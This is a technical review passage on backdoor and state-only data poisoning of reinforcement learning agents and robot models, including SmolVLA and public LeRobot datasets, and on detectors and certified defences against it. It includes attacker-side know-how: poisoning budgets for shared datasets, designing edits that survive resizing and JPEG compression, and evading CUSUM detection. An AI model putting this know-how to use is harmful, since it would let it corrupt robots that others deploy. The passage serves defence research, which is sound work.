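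Daze was less reliable against deep Q-learning. On Breakout, it succeeded 74% of the time with the trigger on 0.3% of steps, and 90% with the trigger on 1%.

### Two attacks on physical robots

Rathbun and colleagues also trained an agent to drive a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, across an intersection after a second robot had passed. The agent's input was a stack of eight depth-camera images. The trigger, a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling, was meant to make the TurtleBot accelerate. In a second task, a Fetch robot carried a ball on a plate, and the trigger was meant to make the robot turn sharply left.

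Videos show both robots completing their tasks without the foam and crashing with it. In simulation, the agents took the target action 92% and 93% of the time, although the paper's table labels the tasks "Real World Environments". The hardware evidence consists of the videos and recorded velocities from a few runs, which show that the backdoor can carry over to a real robot but not how often it does. The researchers had also built the physical rooms to look nearly identical to the simulated ones.

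*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates on a physical robot, a TurtleBot3 that steers using a camera image and 36 distance readings from a LiDAR, a laser range sensor. The trigger is a printed patch on the floor that covers 3.6% of the image. An attacker can place a patch in front of the camera but can't control the LiDAR readings, so the same patch comes with different readings each time.

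The DGBA attack uses an image generator to produce many versions of a patch, varies their size and brightness, and trains the agent on them in simulation. It adds patches to the 5% of training steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative.

| Attack on a PPO agent | Reached the goal without the patch | Target behaviour with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
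| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| DGBA with one fixed patch | 86.0% | 43.4% |
| DGBA without size and brightness changes | 88.5% | 56.7% |

SleeperNets worked almost perfectly on Atari but only about a fifth of the time on the robot, which suggests that an attack's success in a simulated game is a poor predictor of its success on hardware.

Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of fixed triggers to the sensors that the attacker can't control. This is plausible, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of those sensors. Lighting and viewing angle also vary in a real room, and the researchers didn't test a robot without LiDAR for comparison. They don't give the number of trials behind the percentages.

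DGBA also changes more than the training states. Its stated threat model lets the attacker change only camera images, and the attack does leave the LiDAR readings and rewards alone. But after each ordinary PPO update, the training algorithm runs an extra update that pushes the agent's speed and steering toward the attacker's chosen values whenever the patch is present. In effect, the attacker supplies false actions and controls part of the training code. The 83.5% figure therefore doesn't measure what altered images would achieve alone.

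### Whether invisible changes would survive

The foam shape and the floor patch were large enough for a camera to pick up easily. Tiny pixel changes are more easily lost, and whether they survive depends on where the attacker makes them. Foley and colleagues changed the states in each training batch directly, so no later processing could remove their edits. An attacker who tampers with a camera link or a shared video file has to make changes that survive resizing and compression.

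Huang and colleagues' camera produces 640 by 480 pixel images, which the software shrinks to 84 by 84, so each final pixel replaces about 44 original ones. Suppose the software averages those 44 pixels. If an attacker raises or lowers each one by 1 independently of its neighbours, the average typically changes by only about 0.15 (1/√44), and rounding to a whole number usually removes the change. If the attacker moves all 44 in the same direction, the average changes by the full 1. A sensible attacker would therefore design the edit at the smaller size and then enlarge it.

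JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. At medium quality, it rounds the finest patterns to multiples of 50 or more. An edit with an epsilon of 1 can change a pattern's strength by at most 8, so rounding will usually erase the edit. An edit with an epsilon of 8 can change it by up to 64, so it is more likely to survive.

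Experiments on image classifiers support this reasoning. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, compressed poisoned training images. Two clean-label attacks, the type most similar to state-only poisoning, then succeeded only 10% and 17% of the time on a road-sign dataset. When the attacker controlled the compression and preserved the fine detail that the attack needed, success rose to 45% and 50%. A trigger designed around compression worked almost every time, and still worked 89% to 96% of the time after the images were compressed again at the default JPEG quality.

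Even attacks that weren't designed to withstand compression can survive it. *Shadowcast* (2024), an attack on models that handle images and text, remained effective in three of four tasks after the training images were JPEG-compressed. Random cropping is a similar obstacle, and it weakened Geiping and colleagues' attack.

No published study appears to have measured whether invisible edits to reinforcement learning data still work after compression or resizing. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, which attacked the live observations of four world-model agents on simulated control tasks. JPEG compression and a smoothing filter restored part of the lost performance, but less when the attacker accounted for them. They helped least on a pole-balancing task, possibly because they blurred the thin pole the agent needed to see. These agents had trained on clean data,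 so the results don't show whether compression would stop poisoned data from teaching a wrong action.

A target state is also harder to define on a robot. An Atari game can reproduce an image exactly, but sensor noise and small changes in lighting make every camera image slightly different. The agent would have to take the induced action on similar images too, as may have happened in Seaquest.

### Shared datasets and simulators as entry points

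LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, lets people publish recordings of robots that others can use as training data. By September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in its format, according to *LeRobot* (2026). The recordings are mostly demonstrations for a robot to imitate, so they resemble Kalra and colleagues' driving data more than records of trial and error with rewards.

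Developers train robot models on strangers' recordings. Hugging Face pretrained SmolVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions, on its *Community Dataset v1*, which combines 128 datasets from 55 contributors. Its staff selected datasets by frame rate, number of episodes and video quality. A larger Hugging Face collection, *Lerobot Community Datasets v3*, has 791 datasets and 50,622 episodes. Its listed cleaning steps deal with missing files, incompatible formats and mismatched cameras. None of these checks would catch a small change to the pixels of a valid video.

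One contributor could supply enough data to poison 5% of the episodes in this collection, which is the rate in Foley and colleagues' Breakout watermark attack. At an average of 64 episodes per dataset, that would take about 40 datasets, and the most active contributor has uploaded 57. Matching the 25% rate from Seaquest would take almost 200 datasets.

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, showed that a less subtle attack needs little data. They trained SmolVLA to pick up a Lego brick with a real robot arm, using 320 clean episodes and three poisoned ones that paired the word "!Imperio" in the instruction with one fixed arm position. The robot then completed the task about half the time with normal instructions and never when the instruction included the word. With only one poisoned episode, it succeeded 6.7% of the time when given the word. An unpoisoned model given the word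 succeeded only 27.8% of the time, so the strange word itself caused some of the failures.

This attack replaced every recorded action and repeated one camera frame for the whole episode, so anyone watching the video would notice. Other attacks on physical robot arms use ordinary objects as triggers. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), altering five episodes, 10% of the data, made an arm drop a part in up to ten out of ten trials. *State Backdoor* (2026) instead uses a slight change in the robot's starting position as the trigger.

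LeRobot datasets store camera recordings as compressed MP4 video, so invisible pixel edits would also have to survive compression. But a contributor who uploads finished MP4 files controls that compression, much like the attacker in Li and colleagues' study. The contributor could also read the parameters of a public model such as SmolVLA, though usually not the parameters of a model that someone else later trains from it.

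A malicious developer of a third-party simulator can change every state before the agent sees it. Users expect some odd images, because simulators often add random noise and sensor faults to prepare agents for the real world. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code users can inspect. Foley and colleagues' attack would be hard to run from a simulator, however, because gradient alignment needs the agent's parameters and advantages, and the simulator receives the agent's actions but neither of these.

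### The incident record

A limited news search found no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a deployed agent through its observations. The search didn't cover incident databases or security advisories, which may record one. The closest result was a laboratory demonstration. *AI Robots Fall Prey to Trigger Words* (gHale, 2026) reports that computer scientists at Binghamton University used hidden trigger words in language models to make robots perform dangerous actions.

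A lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried this attack. If a poisoned robot crashed, its owner would probably blame a faulty sensor or poor training, since agents also make mistakes without being attacked. The owner might need an untouched copy of the data to find the altered images. After online training with PPO, even the poisoned data may no longer exist.

If victims recognised and reported one attack in twenty, ten attacks would produce no reports about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a hundred would produce none less than 1% of the time. A thorough search that found nothing would therefore be decent evidence against widespread use, provided the one-in-twenty guess was about right. State-only poisoning is also likely to be rare because it takes more skill and access than most attacks, and someone who can write to a robot dataset could replace the actions instead, as Bühler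 and Schutera did.

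## Tests of whether an observer can detect the changes

Foley and colleagues conclude that an observer would find it very hard to tell that their attack had happened. That seems right for someone who only watches the training frames, but a developer can also compare files, run statistical tests on the data, check the trained agent's score or search the agent for hidden triggers. Such checks may easily detect a change that nobody can see.

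### A person looking at frames

Foley and colleagues support their claim that people can't see the edits only with printed examples. In a proper test, viewers would try to pick out the edited frames from a shuffled set, where guessing would be right half the time.

Simple software would make the changes much easier to see. Much of a Breakout frame is black, with every pixel at 0. Values can't go below 0, so an edit with an epsilon of 1 leaves a scatter of 0s and 1s in those areas. Stretching the contrast until a 1 looks white would make the scatter obvious. The attacker could leave the black areas alone, but having far fewer pixels to change would weaken the attack. This check wouldn't work on camera images, where sensor noise already changes pixels by a level or more between frames.

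### Comparing the data with trusted originals

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing one pixel by one level changes the fingerprint, so keeping the edits small doesn't protect the attacker from a hash check.

To detect tampering by comparing fingerprints, the developer needs one taken before the attack and kept where the attacker can't replace it. The comparison would detect changes made to a dataset after its publication, but not poisoning by the publisher, whose fingerprint would match the poisoned files, or tampering on a camera link, where the first saved copy is already altered. Innocent changes such as recompressing a video also change the fingerprint, so a mismatch does not prove an attack.

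In games and simulators, a developer could also replay the recorded actions in a trusted copy and subtract one set of frames from the other. This works because a simulator that starts from the same random seed and receives the same actions can usually reproduce the same frames, and state-only poisoning leaves the recorded actions intact. The check isn't possible for a physical robot, which can't repeat its experience exactly.

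Online training with PPO is harder to check, since the edited frames may exist only briefly in memory. The developer would have to save each frame as it leaves the game and compare it with what the learner trains on. An attacker who controls the training machine could disable this check.

### Comparing copies within the data

Even without the originals, a developer can compare duplicates. Each Breakout image appears in four stacked states. A replay memory that stores every state twice, once as a next state and once as a starting state, therefore holds eight copies of the image, spread over five transitions. If an attacker edits one copy, it no longer matches the other seven. This comparison needs no model or threshold and can detect an edit of any size.

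Some programs save memory by storing each image once and building the stacks when needed. These programs have no duplicates to compare, and an edit to the stored image changes all eight uses of it.

An attacker can avoid a mismatch by changing every copy of an image, but this alters more of the data and can make each edit less effective. Each image appears in five transitions, so editing 1% of images, spaced well apart, alters about 5% of transitions. Those transitions have different actions and advantages, so they may require opposite changes to the same image. Suppose that a given pixel is equally likely to need raising or lowering in each of the four states containing the image, independently of the others, and that all four states matter equally. An attacker who follows the majority then keeps, on average, a net 1.5 of the four contributions, or 38%.

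The consistent version of SWAAP, which changes both copies of an altered state, did less damage than the standard attack and also seems to have been easier to detect with a different test. Hu and colleagues measured the average gap between the recorded next states and the clean model's predictions, as a fraction of the size of the prediction. On humanoid-walk, this gap was 0.090 for both clean data and the standard attack, but 0.102 for the consistent version, even though the attacker selected half as many transitions. This is probably because the altered state is also the starting point for the next prediction, which then differs from the recorded state too. Hu and colleagues don't give the stealth weight for this version, so a looser setting may explain part of the difference.

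Robot data allow similar checks within a single state. For example, if a joint turns by 0.1 radians in 0.05 seconds, the recorded velocity should be about 2 radians per second.

### A statistical test on prediction errors

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a defender could find SWAAP's altered recordings from a run of unusually large prediction errors. Their detector uses a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total,

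S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + *x*_t − *m* − κ),

where *x*_t is the clean model's error at step *t*, *m* is the median error on clean recordings and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. With *m* = 0.30 and κ = 0.05, three errors of 0.50 in a row raise the total to 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45. A normal error of 0.30 then lowers it to 0.40. A recording's score is the highest total it reaches, and the detector flags scores above a threshold chosen to give false alarms on about 5% of clean recordings.

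The AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned recording scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A higher stealth weight keeps the edits closer to the size of the model's normal errors.

| Task | Stealth weight | AUC | Poisoned recordings flagged | Clean recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.1 | 0.864 | 20 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
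| Push | 0.5 | 0.550 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Push | 0.9 | 0.509 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Humanoid-walk | 0.1 | 0.665 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Humanoid-walk | 0.9 | 0.520 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The detector identified the aggressive attack on push fairly well but was useless against the stealthy one. The humanoid-walk results followed the same pattern, but ten recordings of each kind are too few to estimate the rates reliably.

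The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because the detector measured errors with the same clean model that the attacker had used to design the edits. SWAAP had in effect tuned its edits to the detector's error measure. A defender with a separately trained model would measure different errors and might detect the edits better.

The poisoning also hardly changed the average gap between data and predictions on the two tasks. The gap went from 0.080 to 0.081 on push and stayed at 0.090 on humanoid-walk, but it rose from 0.028 to 0.034 on cheetah-run. These averages cover the whole dataset, and the attacker altered only a tenth of it, so the gap for the altered cheetah-run transitions must have grown by about 0.06 on average, which is twice the normal gap. The same detector might have found those transitions more easily.

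Hu and colleagues also plotted 500 altered states along the two main directions in which the data vary, and these largely overlapped with the originals. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge. Each state has 512 numbers, and an attacker can spread small changes over all of them without moving the state far in any two directions.

### What an alarm would be worth

The hit and false-alarm rates in this test count whole recordings, which on push are 100 steps long, so they don't show which transitions in a flagged recording the attacker changed. In a set of 50 such recordings, editing one step in each alters 1% of the transitions but 100% of the recordings. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines separate counts of changed transitions and changed recordings for its certificates, which are proved limits on the damage.

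Suppose a developer gathers 1,000 push recordings, 50 of them poisoned. At the published rates, the detector would flag 57 (6%) of the 950 clean recordings.

| Attack | Poisoned recordings flagged | Clean recordings flagged | Share of flagged recordings that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive (stealth weight 0.1) | 20 | 57 | 26% |
| Stealthy (stealth weight 0.9) | 4 | 57 | 7% |

Picking recordings at random would find a poisoned one 5% of the time, so an alarm provides almost no evidence of the stealthy attack. Even for the aggressive attack, about three in four alarms are false. If only 10 of the 1,000 recordings were poisoned, the share of alarms that are correct would fall to 6% for the aggressive attack and 1% for the stealthy one.

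Counting alarms by contributor would help against the aggressive attack. If one person had supplied all 50 poisoned recordings, 20 would set off the alarm, compared with about three for an honest contributor, and that difference would be hard to explain by chance. With the stealthy attack, the count would be four instead of three, and the developer would have no reason to be suspicious.

### Removing suspicious records

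A developer could also discard the most suspicious transitions without deciding whether anyone had tampered with them. Hu and colleagues tested TRIM, which repeatedly drops the transitions with the largest prediction errors and trains on the rest. Dropping 20% made the damage worse. On humanoid-walk, the poisoned agent's return fell from 521 without TRIM to 183 with it, compared with 866 for a clean agent.

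They conjecture that the poison leads the filter to remove clean transitions. But even if every dropped transition were clean, the poisoned share would rise only from 10% to 12.5% (500 of 4,000). In their separate test of poisoning rates, the agent still reached a return of 242 with a poisoned share of 30%, so the higher share can't easily explain the whole drop. Which clean transitions the filter removes may matter more, since the model often has most to learn from those with the largest errors. Returns varied by more than 300 points between episodes, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

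Filters have done better on image classifiers. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) tested several against gradient-matching poison, the kind that Foley and colleagues adapted for Atari. They poisoned 14% of a small training set, with an epsilon between 10 and 30, and kept only the attacks that succeeded without a defence. A filter that compares each image with its nearest neighbours let 48% of these attacks through. Another, spectral signatures, let 66% through and also cut the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 65%. Their own filter reduced the attack's success rate to 4% with almost no loss of accuracy.

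This filter passes each image through a network trained earlier on other data. It records the mean and variance of the activity at several layers and compares them with the averages for each class. If the values for a picture labelled "ship" are closer to the frog averages, the filter removes it. De Gaspari and colleagues argue that poison meant to make a frog pass for a ship has to produce frog-like activity inside the network to work, and their measurements support this.

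It isn't clear how to use the same idea in reinforcement learning. In Breakout the recorded action takes the place of the label, and frames where the agent moved left look much like frames where it moved right, so there may be no typical "left" frame to compare against. The edits in this test were also larger than those on Atari, and the attackers had not designed them to get past this filter.

### Checking the trained agent

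An operator would probably notice the halved scores on Seaquest, but the developer would need several clean agents for comparison to recognise a loss as small as SWAAP's 4% on cheetah-run.

A target-state attack may leave the score unchanged, particularly if ordinary test games never reach the target state.

The developer can also measure how well a world model predicts the next state. The table shows the prediction error, as a fraction of that state's size, for clean models, the earlier random-change control and SWAAP.

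| Task | Clean | Random-change control | SWAAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.080 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| Pen-twirling | 0.057 | 0.079 | 0.101 |
| Humanoid-walk | 0.092 | 0.103 | 0.110 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| Dog-walk | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.061 |

The error rose on all five tasks and more than doubled on push. Random changes raised the error on push just as much, so a high error shows that something is wrong with the data but not that someone is attacking. A developer would still have good reason to reject the update.

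Hu and colleagues regard this as a late defence, because a robot may do harm before anyone notices the errors. A developer could measure the error on trusted recordings before deploying the model, but it might look smaller there than in use. A planner favours actions whose value the model overestimates, so it tends to lead the robot into situations where the model is most wrong.

### Evaluation from stored data

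Sometimes a developer can't safely try out a new policy, such as one that chooses medical treatments. The developer can instead use *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates the policy's return from data collected under a different policy. An attacker who can edit that data can distort the evaluation as well as the training.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on off-policy evaluation that changes only the states. It was tested on data from simulated cancer and HIV treatment and from three control tasks. The attack calculates how strongly each record affects the estimated return, then shifts the most influential records in the direction that changes the estimate most. An attacker can use this to get a bad policy approved or a good one rejected.

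Many evaluation methods rely on *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would likely have produced. Suppose the old policy took each of five recorded actions with probability 0.5, and the new policy would take each with probability 1. The episode's weight is (1/0.5)⁵ = 32. The evaluator often has to estimate the old policy's probabilities from the data. If edited states lower each estimate from 0.5 to 0.25, the weight becomes (1/0.25)⁵ = 1,024, even though every recorded action and reward is genuine.

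Weighted importance sampling divides the result by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate between the lowest and highest returns in the data. Per-decision importance sampling, in the form that Lobo and colleagues attacked, has no such limit. The table gives the error the attack caused in each of these methods, and in one that fits a value function instead. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

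| Task | Fitted value function | Per-decision importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 343–441% | 1.4–2.4% | 0–0.1% |
| Cancer treatment | 0.9–1.0% | 9–11% | 0.7% |
| Grid world | 95–98% | 97–98% | 0% |
| Mountain car | 0.05–0.07% | 98–100% | 100% |

Lobo and colleagues conclude that weighted importance sampling is usually among the more robust methods, but its estimate on the mountain car task was off by 100%. No method in the table was safe on every task. Running several methods and checking whether their estimates disagree would be a sensible precaution, though they can also disagree on clean data.

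These edits were not necessarily small. Each could be up to half the typical distance between two states in the dataset, enough to move a record halfway toward a quite different one. The share of records edited is unclear. In their introduction, Lobo and colleagues attribute the HIV error of over 340% to changing 3% to 5% of the states, but their results table lists the share for that error as 1.0, which by their definition means every record.

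They also evaluated fixed policies they had trained separately. They did not test whether one set of edits could both corrupt an agent and make its estimated return look good.

### Searching for hidden triggers

Some defences search for inputs that make a trained agent misbehave. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that here tries many sequences of inputs and spends more time on those that lower the agent's reward. The method needs a simulator in which to try the sequences, but not the agent's parameters or training data.

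In Chen and colleagues' simulated robot contests, the trigger is a series of movements by the opponent. Their search found a working trigger in 99.7% of runs with human-shaped robots and 94.6% with four-legged ones, whereas random search found one in 3% and 59%. In the hardest version of a wireless-network task, where the trigger rarely took effect, the search's success rate was 73.5%. It raised no false alarms on clean agents. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare triggers.

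Their method for Atari instead divides the screen into 49 squares and paints over them one at a time. If painting over exactly one square changes the agent's action, that square gets a vote. The square containing the trigger received between 70% and 94% of the votes, depending on the pattern. But the researchers had already added the trigger to about a tenth of the frames, so the method can find a trigger only once an attacker is showing it to the agent.

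The search would also probably miss Foley and colleagues' watermark, which covers an area equal to about 12 of the 49 squares. Painting over one square would leave most of the pattern in place. A search with larger patches might find it. A person watching the deployed agent could see the watermark, but might take it for part of the scenery.

De Gaspari and colleagues call attacks on a target state *triggerless*. The cue is an entire ordinary state, so a defender has no added patch to find, paint over or reconstruct.

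A defender could instead test the agent in a very large number of states. If it misbehaved in one of every million states that play can reach, the defender would have to sample about three million at random for a 95% chance of including one. The fault would also be hard to recognise, since clean agents make odd choices too and one bad move may not reduce the reward. The search would be easier if the induced action had spread to similar states, as the Seaquest scores suggest. It would miss any target state that never comes up in the simulator.

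### Which claims of stealth rest on a test

Of the four attacks below, only SWAAP has published detector results.

| Attack | Claim about detection | Evidence reported |
|---|---|---|
| State-only poisoning on Atari (Foley and colleagues) | An onlooker would struggle to notice it | Example frames, but no detection test |
| SWAAP (Hu and colleagues) | It evades the detectors they tested | CUSUM on two tasks, trimming on one, and average prediction gaps on twelve |
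| Changes proportional to TD error (Qiu and colleagues) | It evades statistical and spectral defences | Returns on Walker2d, but no detector results |
| Poisoned off-policy evaluation (Lobo and colleagues) | Limiting the edits keeps them from standing out | Evaluation errors, but no detector results in the main text |

Hu and colleagues are also the most careful in their claims. They say that their results do not rule out detection by stronger detectors, and that the poisoned model can be distinguished from a clean one.

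The claim by Qiu and colleagues is the hardest to accept without a test, because their attack shifts each record in the direction that increases its TD error, with the largest shifts where the error is already high. A defender with a value network trained on clean data could rank the records by TD error, and many of the altered ones should appear near the top.

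## Provable limits on the damage, and training that tolerates poison

A developer who can't find the poisoned records can still limit how much those records change the trained agent. Two methods for offline learning come with a certificate, a proven limit on the damage from any attack up to a given size, including attacks not yet invented. Other methods are supported only by experiments, and the kind of poison used in those experiments matters a great deal.

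### A vote among separately trained policies

*COPA* divides the dataset so that each record can influence only a small part of the final agent. It has three steps:

1. Compute a number from each recorded trajectory (one whole game) and use it to assign the trajectory to one of, say, 50 groups. For Atari games, this number is the sum of all the pixel values in the trajectory.
2. Train a separate policy on each group.
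3. In each state, let the 50 policies vote and take the action with the most votes.

A trajectory's group depends only on its own contents, so poisoning one trajectory doesn't move the others to different groups. Adding or removing a trajectory affects one policy, but altering one can affect two, because new pixel values may change the sum and move the trajectory to another group. COPA therefore counts an alteration as two changes.

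Suppose 38 policies vote for left, 10 for right and 2 for staying put. Each corrupted policy can move one vote from left to right, which narrows the 28-vote gap by 2. After 13 changes, left still leads by 25 to 23. The certificate for this state is therefore 13 changes, or 6 altered trajectories. This holds however the policies learn and whatever the attacker writes in the records.

The certificate can't exceed about half the number of policies, however large the dataset. With 50 deep Q-learning policies, the average certificate was 16.8 changes in the game Freeway and 2.1 in Breakout. That is about eight altered trajectories out of 121,892 in Freeway and one out of 209,049 in Breakout.

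The games differ because moving forward is nearly always right in Freeway, so the policies agree, while in Breakout the best move keeps changing. The votes are likely to be closest at what COPA calls *bottleneck states*, such as when the ball is about to reach the paddle. One variant adds up the votes from the last few steps to widen the margin. This helped slightly in Freeway but cut the average score in Breakout from 60 to 15, probably because the paddle reacted too late.

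Voting also has drawbacks, because each policy learns from a fiftieth of the data and the agent has to run 50 networks at every step. On Breakout, a single policy trained on all the data scored 98 and the simple vote scored 60, although scores varied so much between games that the size of the drop is uncertain. On Freeway, the scores were 12 and 11.

COPA can also compute a lower bound on the total reward in a game without randomness. It finds every action that a given amount of poisoning could cause at each step, follows all the resulting games and takes the lowest score. The number of possible games grows exponentially, so the search covered only the first 75 steps of Breakout, by which point the unpoisoned agent had scored 2.

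A developer who pools recordings from strangers could group them by contributor instead of by pixel sum. One contributor could then corrupt only one vote, no matter how many recordings they uploaded, unless they opened several accounts. Nobody appears to have tested this on robot data.

### Training with added noise

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* bases its guarantee on *differential privacy*, a technique developed to stop anyone from working out from a trained model whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If nobody can work that out, the record can't have changed the model much.

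At each update, the training program picks a random batch of transitions and computes a gradient for each one. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which limits how much a single transition can change the model. It then adds random noise to hide most of the remaining effect. A second version applies this protection to whole trajectories. It trains a temporary copy of the model on each sampled trajectory, limits the total change in that copy's parameters, averages the changes and adds noise.

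Because of the noise, training on the same data gives a different agent each time. The guarantee concerns the probabilities of these outcomes. For any set of possible agents *S*, and any two datasets that differ in at most *r* records,

Pr(agent from dataset 1 is in *S*) ≤ e^*k* × Pr(agent from dataset 2 is in *S*) + δ.

The number *k* measures how much the changed records can affect the result, and δ is a small allowance for rare failures. (*k* is usually written as epsilon, which here is unrelated to the limit on pixel changes.) More noise makes *k* smaller, and more changed records make it larger.

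The bound on average return follows directly. If returns lie between 0 and *b*, then

poisoned average ≥ e^(−*k*) × (clean average − *b*δ).

Suppose the clean average is 268, the highest possible return is 800, δ is 0.001 and *k* is 0.5. The poisoned average is then at least 0.607 × (268 − 0.8) = 162. If each changed record adds at most 0.01 to *k*, this bound applies to 50 changed records, and about 69 lower the bound to half the clean average. The defender also has to estimate the clean average from test games. With the 500 games in the experiments, allowing for chance can subtract up to another 8.7% of the highest possible return.

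For single actions, the defence trains 50 agents and counts how many prefer each action in a given state. Suppose 90% of all agents that this training could produce would choose left and 10% would choose right. Ignoring δ, poisoning can lower left's share to no less than 0.9 × e^(−*k*) and raise right's to no more than 0.1 × e^*k*. Left stays ahead as long as *k* is below 1.10, or about 109 records at 0.01 each. With a split of 60% to 40%, the limit is about 20 records. The true shares must also be estimated from only 50 agents. Even if all 50 choose left in Breakout, the method can only establish with confidence that at least 85% of possible agents would.

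This certificate protects the most popular action among the 50 agents, so the developer has to deploy all of them and use their vote to choose each action. A single agent might still choose a different action.

The table shows the results for deep Q-learning. The last two columns give how many records, on average, could be changed without changing the favoured action.

| Game | Noise level | Average return | Transitions | Trajectories |
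|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | None | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway | 1.0 | 16.9 | 128 | 33 |
| Freeway | 3.0 | 16.0 | 160 | 102 |
| Breakout | None | 385 | – | – |
| Breakout | 1.0 | 367 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | 1.5 | 321 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | 2.0 | 268 | 17.7 | 16.9 |

At the highest noise level, the Breakout agent was protected against about 18 changed transitions out of two million, but lost 30% of its return. Another learner, C51, had the highest average protection on Breakout, at 22 transitions, but its return fell from 389 to 103.

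These figures depend on Rényi differential privacy, a refined form of differential privacy that bounds the combined effect of many noisy updates more tightly. With the standard form, the average for Freeway at the highest noise level falls from 160 transitions to 20.5, and the average for Breakout falls from 17.7 to 0.18.

Protection also varies more between states than the averages show. At the lowest noise level in Breakout, one state could withstand 99 changed transitions, but the average was 3.4. With that average, at most about a third of the steps can have withstood ten changes. An attacker who picks the target state would look for one with little protection. In Foley and colleagues' Breakout target state, a vote would probably have been certified against very few changes, if any, because clean agents had no strong preference there.

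### What the headline figure of 7% counts

According to the paper's abstract, performance drops by no more than half with up to 7% of the training data poisoned. This result is for average return in Freeway, with up to 70 of the dataset's 976 trajectories (7.17%) poisoned.

The paper compares this with 0.008% for COPA. The new figure is almost 900 times higher, mostly because it is a percentage of a much smaller dataset. COPA's Freeway dataset had 121,892 trajectories, so 0.008% is about 10 poisoned trajectories. The new method tolerates about seven times as many.

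A limit on trajectories is useful against a contributor who uploads a few bad recordings, because it holds even if the attacker rewrites every step of those 70 games. It does little against poison spread thinly across many games. Editing one transition in each of 71 games exceeds the limit, although it changes less than 0.004% of the transitions. The separate certificate for transitions tolerates changes to roughly 700 of them, or 0.035% of the data.

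The table compares the certificates for transitions with the poisoning rates of published attacks, scaled to a dataset of two million.

| Certificate or attack | Share of transitions | Number out of 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for one action, Breakout (highest average) | 0.001% | 22 |
| Certificate for one action, Freeway (highest average) | 0.008% | 160 |
| Certificate for half the average return, Freeway | About 0.035% | About 700 |
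| TrojDRL, which also changes rewards | 0.025% | 500 |
| Removal of rare patterns, which also changes actions | 1% | 20,000 |
| Red patch on driving demonstrations | 2.31% | 46,200 |
| State-only watermark, Breakout | 5% | 100,000 |
| State-only attack on one target state, Seaquest | 25% | 500,000 |

The state-only watermark attack used a poisoning rate more than 4,000 times the best average certificate for single actions in the same game. The comparison is rough because the attack targeted an online PPO agent, and it slightly understates the certificates' protection if the attacker concentrates the poison. Counted in whole trajectories, the certificate for single actions covers 102 of 976 in Freeway (about 10%) and 17 of 3,648 in Breakout (about 0.5%).

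An attack that exceeds a certificate's limit doesn't necessarily succeed. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the noise-trained agents had an average return of 87. Reversing the rewards in 20% of the trajectories lowered it to 61, still above the 23 guaranteed by the certificate. The paper's experiments covered only attacks on rewards, so they don't show how far the method's returns would exceed the guarantee if an attacker edited states.

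### Why a bound on return misses a single bad action

A certificate for average return gives little protection against an attack on one target state. Suppose the Breakout agent averages 268 points and meets the target state in one game out of a thousand. Even if its mistake there loses it all the points from that game, the average falls by about 0.3 points, while a guarantee of half the return would allow a fall of 134.

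TrojDRL shows the same problem with a trigger. Its poisoning rate is below the Freeway limit for average return, so the certificate would cover an attack of its size. But the attack isn't designed to lower the agent's ordinary score, so it could succeed without violating the certificate. A developer who can safely measure the agent's return in test games also has less need for the certificate.

Certificates for single actions are the right kind of guarantee, and they still work if the developer's data already contain poison. If the vote on the poisoned data can withstand 20 changes and the attacker made no more than 20, the clean data would have led to the same action. However, the developer has to compute the certificate separately for each state, and can't do so for a target state that never comes up in testing.

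### Why small edits get no extra protection

Both certificates are based on the number of changed records, regardless of how much each one changed. They cover an attacker who can replace a record with anything, including a false action and a huge reward. An attacker who can change each pixel by only one level is much weaker, but the certified number stays the same.

A certificate for small edits would have to bound how much a training gradient can change when each pixel in a state changes by at most epsilon. This is hard for deep networks because many tiny changes can add up, as in the worked example with 7,056 pixels. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) mentions a certificate for changes of limited size, but it covers changes to training labels in linear models.

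### Online training

No published certificate appears to cover deep reinforcement learning agents that gather their own data. The number of changed records is a poor measure of poisoning in that setting, because one early edit can make every later transition differ from the clean run.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* comes closest, with certificates against an attacker who watches a model learn and adapts the poison. However, it covers machine learning in general and doesn't address agents whose actions determine their future data. Theorists have also proved bounds for simplified forms of reinforcement learning. According to the multi-level paper, these usually describe the gap to an ideal policy that nobody can compute, so they don't give a developer a usable number.

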